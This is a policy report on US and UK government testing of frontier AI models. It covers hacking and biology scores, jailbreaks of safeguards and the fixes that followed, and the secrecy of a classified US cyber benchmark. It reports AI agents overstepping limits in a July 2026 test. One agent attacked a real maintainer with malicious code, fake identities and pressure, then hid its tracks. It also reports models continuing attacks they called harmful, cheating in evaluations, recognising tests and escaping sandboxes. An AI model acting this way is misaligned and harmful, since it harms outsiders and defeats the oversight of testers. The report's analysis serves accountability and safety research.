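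The hacking results were not alarming. In CAISI's test, Sonnet solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges and the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 from public sources and 32 private. Sonnet solved 36% of those that UK AISI rated "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 29% for the best comparison model. Sonnet did somewhat better than the other models in software development. On a US test of improving machine-learning models, where 100% meant the best improvement by humans, it averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model.

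The biology results were less clear. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, Sonnet scored about as well as the comparison models and mostly well below human experts. Sonnet sometimes beat the experts when CAISI gave it bioinformatics software, which analyses genetic and other biological data. These results are from the US institute only, because UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings.

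CAISI tested the safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and in most cases they worked. UK AISI also used private jailbreaks and found that testers could routinely get past the safeguards. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said that the biology and safeguard results showed significant shortcomings and raised "alarming questions". That is a fair description of the safeguard results, but for biology it relies heavily on the pilot with extra software, which is weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory.

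The test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. US AISI (CAISI's former name) and UK AISI (2024) describe the method in more detail. For the hacking tests, the model worked in a sealed virtual computer with standard security tools. It issued commands one at a time, seeing the result of each before issuing the next, until it found the hidden answer or had sent 100 messages. CAISI gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 public challenges, collected by Stanford researchers, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This scoring is sensible for hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again.

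On that measure, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. Its average score on single attempts was 35%, against 30%. On UK AISI's challenges, o1 trailed 79% to 90% at the easier "technical non-expert" level and tied at 46% at apprentice level.

These are small differences on small tests. By the institutes' formula, the standard error on a score of 45% over 40 challenges is about 8 percentage points, so much of o1's four-challenge lead could be due to which challenges were in the set.

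Both tests included the same four models, with the new Sonnet counted among the older ones in December. In the first test, none of the four was reported above 36% on UK AISI's apprentice-level challenges. A month later, the best of them scored 46%. The models hadn't changed, so the extra ten points probably came from the scoring or the software around the models, and perhaps partly from luck. Anyone using such a score to decide whether a model is dangerous would need to know how the testers got it.

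The institutes warned that the scores might understate what o1 could do, because they had limited time and spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it. The early version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools, which they had to work around. They also wrote that nobody should take the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release".

Most of the published US hacking test did not need government involvement, since the challenges were public and a university with access to o1 could have run them. CAISI contributed early access to the model, its own experts, and specialists from the NSA and CISA, who read the records of the attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

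The scores are now mainly of historical interest. A 2024 finding that Claude could solve about a third of a set of competition puzzles is no reason to think Anthropic's newer models are safe. By May 2026 the company was in talks with US officials about Claude Mythos Preview, which MeriTalk said had "advanced hacking capabilities". In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

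### Weaknesses found and fixed in 2025

In their joint work in 2025, CAISI and UK AISI measured what models could do and also attacked the safeguards of products before and after release. They told the developers what they had found and, in many cases, attacked the safeguards again after the developers had repaired them. The developers described the results in two posts on 12 September, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

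| System | Weakness | Developer's account of its response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user | CAISI found two software flaws that an attacker could combine with a hijacking of the agent | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | UK AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse | OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement or its classifiers in response to some of them |
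| Claude's classifiers | False context could mislead the classifiers | Anthropic patched the weakness |
| Claude's classifiers | A universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests, escaped detection | Anthropic restructured its safeguards |
| Claude's classifiers | Disguised or broken-up requests got through | Anthropic improved detection and filtering |
| Claude's classifiers | An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Anthropic was still using the finding to improve its safeguards |

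The flaws in ChatGPT Agent could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and act as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI's ordinary security staff might have missed it, since finding it took knowledge of both conventional hacking and AI.

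The testers had far more access than an outside attacker would. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of their protections, internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic supplied the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, and live classifier scores for each attempt, which let testers see how close an attack came to passing and adjust the next one.

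Anthropic doesn't separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's, so it is hard to judge how much the American agreement contributed to the repairs to Claude.

### Whether the agreements make models safer

The repair to ChatGPT Agent is the best evidence that testing under the agreements leads developers to fix real flaws. OpenAI named the product, the number of flaws, the attack's success rate and the time it took to fix the flaws. A company has little reason to invent flaws that let attackers take over its customers' sessions half the time. Anthropic's accounts of its patch and redesign are less specific, but each still describes a particular weakness and the response to it.

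Other statements in the posts are closer to advertising. OpenAI wrote that the work was "raising the bar for the wider industry", but named no other company that had changed anything. Anthropic wrote that the government teams had "materially improved" its security, but didn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after. OpenAI does report UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and they set off so many warnings while developing an attack that OpenAI would probably have banned a real user before the attack was finished. This is useful information, but it was published by the company that UK AISI was testing.

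The US and UK governments added almost no detail to the companies' accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. UK AISI did the same. Officials would presumably have objected to a false account, so their endorsement is some evidence that the posts are accurate. But it is not an independent report of what they tested, and the posts don't include a public retest by anyone else.

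The fixes may also have prevented less harm than their number suggests. OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI found certain failures only because it had information and permissions that real attackers lack. Some of the other weaknesses might have been found anyway, since OpenAI's safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns. The ChatGPT Agent flaws are stronger evidence that the testing prevented harm, because CAISI found them in the released product.

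The evidence is much weaker for pre-release capability tests. In October 2024 the institutes told Anthropic that they could get past Sonnet's safeguards, and Anthropic then launched the model. NIST's summary doesn't mention any change Anthropic made in response. The launch was defensible, because other models had the same weakness and Sonnet's dangerous skills were modest. But the test can't be credited with making Sonnet safer unless Anthropic made an unannounced change.

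By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Full public reports exist for two joint pre-deployment tests, those of Sonnet and o1. If CAISI published no others, it has released full reports on at most one in twenty evaluations. The true share may be higher, because NIST didn't define "evaluation" and its total may include assessments of models already on the market, some of which CAISI could have published separately. The 2025 posts also include some results but aren't full reports. Even on a generous count, most of the work remains unpublished, and the May announcement included no example of a test delaying or changing a release.

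The need to contain hazards explains only part of this secrecy. Details of an unrepaired jailbreak should stay secret, and so should the existence of an unreleased model if its developer asks. But the two reports from 2024 gave scores and methods without explaining how to carry out an attack, and in 2025 the companies described classes of weakness once they had dealt with most of them. CAISI could probably publish similar accounts of many of its other tests after a delay.

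### The argument over voluntary access

The main objection to the agreements is that they are voluntary, so CAISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. The developer decides which model to hand over, how early, and with how much internal documentation. If CAISI criticises a model too harshly in public, the developer can offer less next time. Even honest staff therefore have a reason to soften their criticism to keep their access to future models.

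CAISI's testing differs from the government's crash tests of cars, in which federal researchers crash the cars, publish the data and set national standards, according to an Associated Press story carried by Head Topics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics quoted in the story fear that someone could alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI values the testing, but it is awkward for CAISI to have a company it tests lobbying for its budget.

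CAISI also depends on the White House's goodwill. Congress hasn't passed any of the draft bills that would establish it in law. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. He had given up shares in Anthropic to take it, but White House officials were worried about his ties to the company, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Developers therefore have reason to wonder whether CAISI will treat them more harshly or more gently depending on their standing with the president.

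Defenders of the agreements can reply that voluntary access came sooner and went deeper than a legal duty would have. They are clearly right about speed. The closest thing to a federal duty was a plan to make AI companies report their safety tests under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the plan in January 2024. The plan rested on the Biden executive order that President Trump rescinded a year later. The California bill also failed. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived the change of president and were supporting product fixes by the summer of 2025.

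The agreements also gave officials deep access. The Defense Production Act plan would have given them the results of a company's own tests, whereas the agreements gave them access to the model itself. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases. It is hard to imagine a legislature in 2024 requiring developers to hand over live classifier scores or hold weekly meetings with the people attacking their products. If a rule had compelled a company to cooperate, its lawyers would probably have advised it to supply only what the rule demanded.

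Developers can cooperate willingly even under a legal duty. Bank examiners see confidential records because the law requires it, and banks still talk to them. Developers required to submit models could also voluntarily give more access than the law demands. The depth of access in 2025 is therefore a good argument against replacing the agreements, but a weaker one against adding a legal minimum. The detailed evidence of deep access also comes from only two developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may have given CAISI just as much access since May 2026, but they haven't published a comparable account.

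Developers may agree to testing partly because of the threat of a law. Anthropic and OpenAI signed while California was considering its bill. CAISI announced the next three agreements one day after reports that the White House was considering compulsory review of new models. The parties must have negotiated for longer than a day, and two cases don't prove much, but a company facing possible compulsion has an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. President Trump's June 2026 order then reduced that pressure by ruling out compulsory licensing.

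## The UK institute's tests and what it publishes

UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill as much as CAISI does, but it publishes far more about its findings, at least on hacking. In 2026 it released results for named models, with the number of attempts, the success rates and the weaknesses of each test. It released much less on biology and chemistry. In July, during one of its hacking tests, models that developers had entrusted to it acted against real people outside the test, and the institute had to explain why this happened.

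### How the institute gets models

Developers first agreed to government testing in voluntary commitments in 2023, and UK AISI had begun pre-deployment tests by February 2024. The institute has since added agreements with individual companies. Those it lists include a research memorandum with Google DeepMind (December 2025) and a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards (May 2026). For hacking tests, developers let the institute switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests.

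Because testing is voluntary, the US government can interrupt this access with a request to the companies. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until US testing was complete, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had since worked with the White House to keep its access. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* described the outcome as a reversal of a White House ban and reported that the institute was testing Google's Gemini.

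The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on computer security. The two publish joint advice, and the institute consulted the NCSC when it built its hardest simulated networks. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute uses its findings in its work with AI companies, "national security partners" and foreign counterparts. These groups presumably see unpublished results.

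### Hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The institute still uses hacking puzzles like those in its 2024 tests with CAISI. Its harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps together.

In April 2026, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level puzzles and a simulated company network. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Taking over the network, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

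The model was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing per attempt, so an attacker who could pay for more might have got further. But the test was easier than a real attack in other ways, because the institute gave the model network access at the start, no defenders were watching, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

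A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of the ranges.

The increase from three successes with the older version to six with the newer one is limited evidence of progress. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence.

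The institute also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

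### The live-internet test of July 2026

UK AISI already had evidence that AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) don't always stay within the task. In April it reported that an agent it had placed in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems, had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator. On 21 July the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Both findings were reasons to watch later tests closely, though neither involved an attack on a third party.

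Four days later, the institute began comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

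| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These rates are rough. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. The other five models averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in one run out of ten would have no incidents in nine runs about 39% of the time.

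In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained harmful code. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

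The institute found no resulting real-world harm, although it said some actions had a limited effect. It admitted that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody at the institute noticed it for up to three days. The institute had no system for watching the test as it ran, so the alert came from general network monitoring. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. Narayan told The Indian Express that the institute had caught the behaviour and "stopped it quickly", which is true only of the response on 28 July.

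### Why the agents acted against real people

Several of the causes were the institute's own choices. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because the need for such instructions had not been clear. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it had to go outside the permitted scope to solve the task. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

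Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind such incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Her criticism fits this test well, because people made the attacks possible by switching off the filters and leaving the connection open. But it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions while GPT-5.6 Sol took two in almost as many runs. The choice of model probably also affected the number of attacks.

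The institute used what it had learned to build safer versions of the same situation. In September it reported tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had examined before public release. The tests ran entirely in simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on simulated software outside the test's scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks when the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

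GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

In October the institute published a closer study of the July case, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from the model's summary of its own work just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 went on with the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly about the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When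 they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models compared often continued an attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers thought this might be partly because it more often recognised that it was being tested.

A model may behave differently when it detects a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. They also note that operators would normally put a prohibition in the original instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably than in a summary of earlier work. Even so, both sets of results suggest that a clear instruction in July would have lowered the risk without removing it, so a tester who needs to protect strangers has to limit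 what the agent can reach.

### What the institute changed

On 28 July the institute stopped all related evaluations and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models. It then announced lasting changes:

- Staff must justify internet access for each test, and cyber ranges will have finer controls on what agents can reach.
- New monitoring will watch tests as they run and be able to flag or block actions outside the scope.
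- Staff will check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.
- The institute will audit past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except those on its cyber ranges. It gave hacking agents the most freedom on those ranges, even though a loosely controlled network connection was most dangerous there. On 1 October the institute published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

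A later test gives some evidence that the changes work. Late in 2026, the institute tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had spent five months building the test and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it was able to finish, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

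The institute made another setup mistake in this test, which let the models start further inside the network than the researchers had intended, Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The mistake made the scores harder to interpret, but it put nobody outside at risk because the institute had switched the internet off this time.

Testing offline may understate a model's ability, because real attackers are online. In July the institute had defended internet access as a way of measuring what a capable human attacker could do. Zero Energy may also have overstated the model's ability because of the head start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably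 break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

### Whether a government tester removes the hazard

The usual argument for government testing is that it keeps unprotected models and results away from thieves. Nothing in the July incident suggests that the institute failed to do so. No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked the institute's systems.

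But the danger in July came from what the agents did through a connection the institute had opened on purpose, which security clearances do nothing to stop. Developers had similar accidents the same summer. OpenAI's agents broke out of one of its internal tests and breached the software platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations after someone misconfigured a test. On this evidence, a government tester is about as likely as a private one to make this kind of mistake, and its privileged access to models without filters can make the consequences worse.

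The NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude on an approved government system don't need an open internet connection, so a model tested offline there would have no comparable way to reach strangers. The July incident is therefore a strong reason not to assume that government hacking tests are safe, but a much weaker argument against classified tests of what a model knows.

The institute handled the aftermath well. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it, in a 35-page technical report that set out its own mistakes. In the report, a government body admits that it didn't watch its own test, which makes it hard to believe the incident was a stunt to show off the developers' powerful tools, as Pinsent Masons noted some commentators suspected of the recent incidents. But the incident would have been hard to keep secret, because the agent had argued with a real maintainer on GitHub,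 a public website for sharing code, and the institute had to contact GitHub and the people affected. Disclosing an accident that left no public trace would be stronger evidence of the institute's openness.

### What it publishes on hacking and on biology

The institute usually publishes enough about its hacking tests for outsiders to judge how strong the evidence is, but not enough to repeat an attack.

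| Test | Published | Left out or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Success rates, number of attempts, computing limits, comparison with other models | The post contains no transcripts or working attack code |
| Live-internet test, July 2026 | Number of runs and actions by model, causes, planned changes | The incident post doesn't name the software project or the people targeted |
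| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Attack rates, types of behaviour, main limitation | The findings came out 25 days after OpenAI published the model's safety document |
| Study of the July case, October 2026 | Experiments, results for several models, excerpts of the models' reasoning | Researchers redacted personal details and the range's code name |
| Zero Energy, late 2026 | Success rates, times, costs, the setup error | The findings came out about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release |

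The institute tested early versions of both Astra models before their release, but the results of these attack tests became public only once the models were out. OpenAI could act on a warning before the launch, but the public could not start preparing until the models were already available.

The institute also wrote of the Astra models that "their capabilities likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". Engadget took this to mean that the test had measured a minimum. The statement could also mean that the institute knew of abilities it had chosen not to describe.

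The institute has published much less on biology and chemistry. The main public source is its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which combines two years of tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the trends report found that AI systems beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. The institute's experts also needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later of two unnamed models, released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

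Between January and late October 2026 the institute published at least seven posts that measured how well AI models hack. It published two on chemistry and biology, both on 26 October, and neither tested whether a named frontier model could help someone make weapons. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models made them safer, but that further training could sometimes undo the effect. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from published descriptions, which matters because companies restrict access to some of those tools.

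In its posts on Mythos Preview and the July incident, the institute doesn't explain why it treats the subjects differently. The most likely reason is that defenders can act on a hacking result. When the institute published the Zero Energy findings, the NCSC told organisations to take vulnerable old systems offline and fix known flaws within hours. A laboratory or hospital can do much less with the news that a particular model helps with one stage of growing a pathogen, while someone planning an attack would learn which model to use.

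This justifies secrecy about particular biological tasks better than secrecy about overall findings. Hacking results can help criminals as well as security managers, yet the institute reported a median cost of $168 for a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. In 2024, CAISI published its biology scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while UK AISI withheld its own. The British questions may have been more sensitive, but UK AISI could probably say whether a named model was more dangerous in biology than its predecessor without saying how.

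### Who can hold the institute to account

UK AISI is part of a government department, so ministers answer for it in Parliament. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September (Narayan, 2026), the minister listed the institute's July test with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he didn't hide it from Parliament. But he also promotes the institute and lobbied the White House to keep its access to models, which makes it awkward for him to judge its mistakes. Ministers can also see results before the public does. The institute shared the Zero Energy findings with the Prime Minister before publishing them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

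Parliamentary committees can question ministers and officials, but they can easily overlook the institute's own conduct, as the first committee letter after the summer's incidents shows. In that letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 4 September 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, questioned Narayan about the Hugging Face breach, asking whether incident reporting was adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She didn't ask about the institute's test, which had become public a month earlier.

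A different committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, questioned the institute in person on 13 October. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a session that began with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The committee then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, including about how they work with the institute. The institute appeared on the last panel with senior government officials.

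The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. It lists gaps in British policy, including no statutory powers to access models, no independent verification of safety claims and no mandatory incident reporting. A legal right of access would protect the institute if a developer stopped cooperating, but it would not by itself give Parliament a way to check the institute's tests.

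UK AISI has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the transcripts of the July attack and the access it needs to review the case. Previously, only a small number of researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. METR can check whether the published account matches what happened, which a parliamentary committee would struggle to do. But UK AISI chose to invite METR and worked out the scope of the review with it, and it has no obligation to do the same after another incident.

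The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to ask a public authority for recorded information, but several exemptions could apply to the institute's work. Officials can withhold information that would damage national security or a company's commercial interests, though they must weigh the harm against the public interest in disclosure. They don't have to do this for information that came from GCHQ or relates to it. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so that exemption could cover much of the correspondence about the hardest cyber ranges. Material that a developer supplied in confidence also has strong protection.

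An independent regulator, the Information Commissioner, can review a refusal and order disclosure. But for the security exemptions, a minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that the exemption applies, and a requester can challenge it only before a tribunal. A request would therefore have the best chance if it asked for the dates of tests, the terms of the memoranda, and when the institute told a developer about a serious finding, rather than for test questions or attack details. A developer could still object that some of these details were confidential.

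## The classified US cyber benchmark and the lawsuit over its rules

The US government took a more secretive course than UK AISI in June 2026, when President Trump ordered officials to build a classified benchmark, a set of tasks for scoring how well AI models hack. The White House has refused to publish the rules officials wrote for using it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, is suing to obtain them. The good reasons for hiding the test questions don't apply to most of the rules.

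### How section 3 of the order works

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave three officials 60 days to build the benchmark and design a voluntary framework around it. They were the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the Director of the NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the head of CISA. They had to consult the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy for the White House), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary acting through the head of NIST. CAISI is part of NIST, so it has only an advisory role.

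The benchmark must measure advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order defines that term only by the threshold, so a model that gave dangerous help with pathogens but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. NIST is not on this list. "Such a determination" could mean choosing the threshold, deciding that a particular model has passed it, or both. It most likely means both, since no other official has either job. The NSA Director has no deadline and doesn't have to give written reasons, and a developer that disagrees cannot appeal.

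The framework has three steps for developers that choose to take part:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", under agreed conditions on confidentiality, security and use.
- The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

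The 30 days therefore end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. They are also a maximum, so a single day of access would satisfy the order. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that President Trump called off a first signing of the order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Thirty days should be enough to run an automated benchmark, but the Congressional Research Service warned that a review of this length might miss some risks.

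Section 3 ends by ruling out mandatory licensing, so on paper a developer can decline the review, or go through it and release the model even if the NSA is alarmed.

But the clause limits only section 3, and elsewhere the order preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. The Mondaq commentary suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue under it for unfair treatment.

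### A hypothetical model in the review

Suppose a company plans to give a new model, Heron, to trusted partners on 3 March 2027 and to the public on 24 March. Suppose also that the benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 60. These numbers are invented because the real ones are secret.

| Date | Event | What the order requires |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The company asks whether Heron is covered | Nothing, because asking is voluntary |
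| 11–28 January | Officials run the benchmark, and Heron solves 64 tasks | A classified process, with results shared "as appropriate" |
| 29 January | The NSA Director designates Heron a covered frontier model | Consultation with other officials, but no deadline |
| 1 February | Government access begins | No more than 30 days before release to partners |
| February | The company and officials choose a bank, a water utility and a maker of industrial controllers as partners | A joint choice, but no selection criteria |
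| 3 March | The partners receive Heron | Nothing on how long they have it before the public |
| 24 March | The company releases Heron to the public | No government approval |

If the Director had taken until 15 February to decide, the government would have had 16 days with Heron unless the company agreed to wait.

Suppose that on 20 February officials discover that Heron can take over a common brand of controller used in water treatment. They can tell the company, which may strengthen Heron's safeguards or postpone the release. They can also warn the controller's manufacturer, which would then have 32 days to repair its product before the public gets Heron. This head start for defenders is the main safety benefit of the scheme. It depends on choosing the right partners, but not on the public knowing what is in the benchmark.

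If Heron had solved 58 tasks instead of 64, it wouldn't have been covered, and the company could have released it the next day. The standard error on a score of about 60% over 100 tasks is roughly 5 percentage points, so a different but equally fair selection of tasks could easily have put Heron below the threshold.

The public might not hear about any of these outcomes. CBS News pointed out that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place.

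### What is known of the unpublished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not describe it. Most of what is public comes from Axios, whose sources had been briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy summarised those reports for the court in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

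According to that summary, a covered model is a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security, but the framework doesn't clearly define either standard. The government holds the model in a high-security environment for 30 days and logs access to it, while officials from several parts of the administration review it. The company's employees would face restrictions on using the model during that time. If that is right, a developer would lose up to a month of work on its newest product, which is a reason to submit it late or not at all. A party to a lawsuit relayed these details from anonymous sources, so they may be incomplete or wrong.

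The framework reportedly excludes open-source models. This is a serious gap, because developers can't recall such models or keep their safeguards in place after release. The framework's voluntary design doesn't explain the exclusion, since a developer planning an open release could still lend the model to the government for a month beforehand.

Sam Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and he called the process "productive", according to CBS News. He is not reported to have said whether the NSA Director designated the model as covered, how long officials had it, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. UK AISI later published how often the same model attacked simulated targets outside the scope of a test.

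The government still refuses to release its records but has since revealed a little more about them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an official index of them. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI developers that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office.

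This suggests a developer submits a list of customers and officials approve names from it. If so, an organisation that isn't already a customer may have little chance of becoming a partner. Elsewhere in the order, President Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. Many of these organisations probably don't buy directly from a frontier developer. The earliest message is from 25 June, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

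### One official as standard-setter and judge

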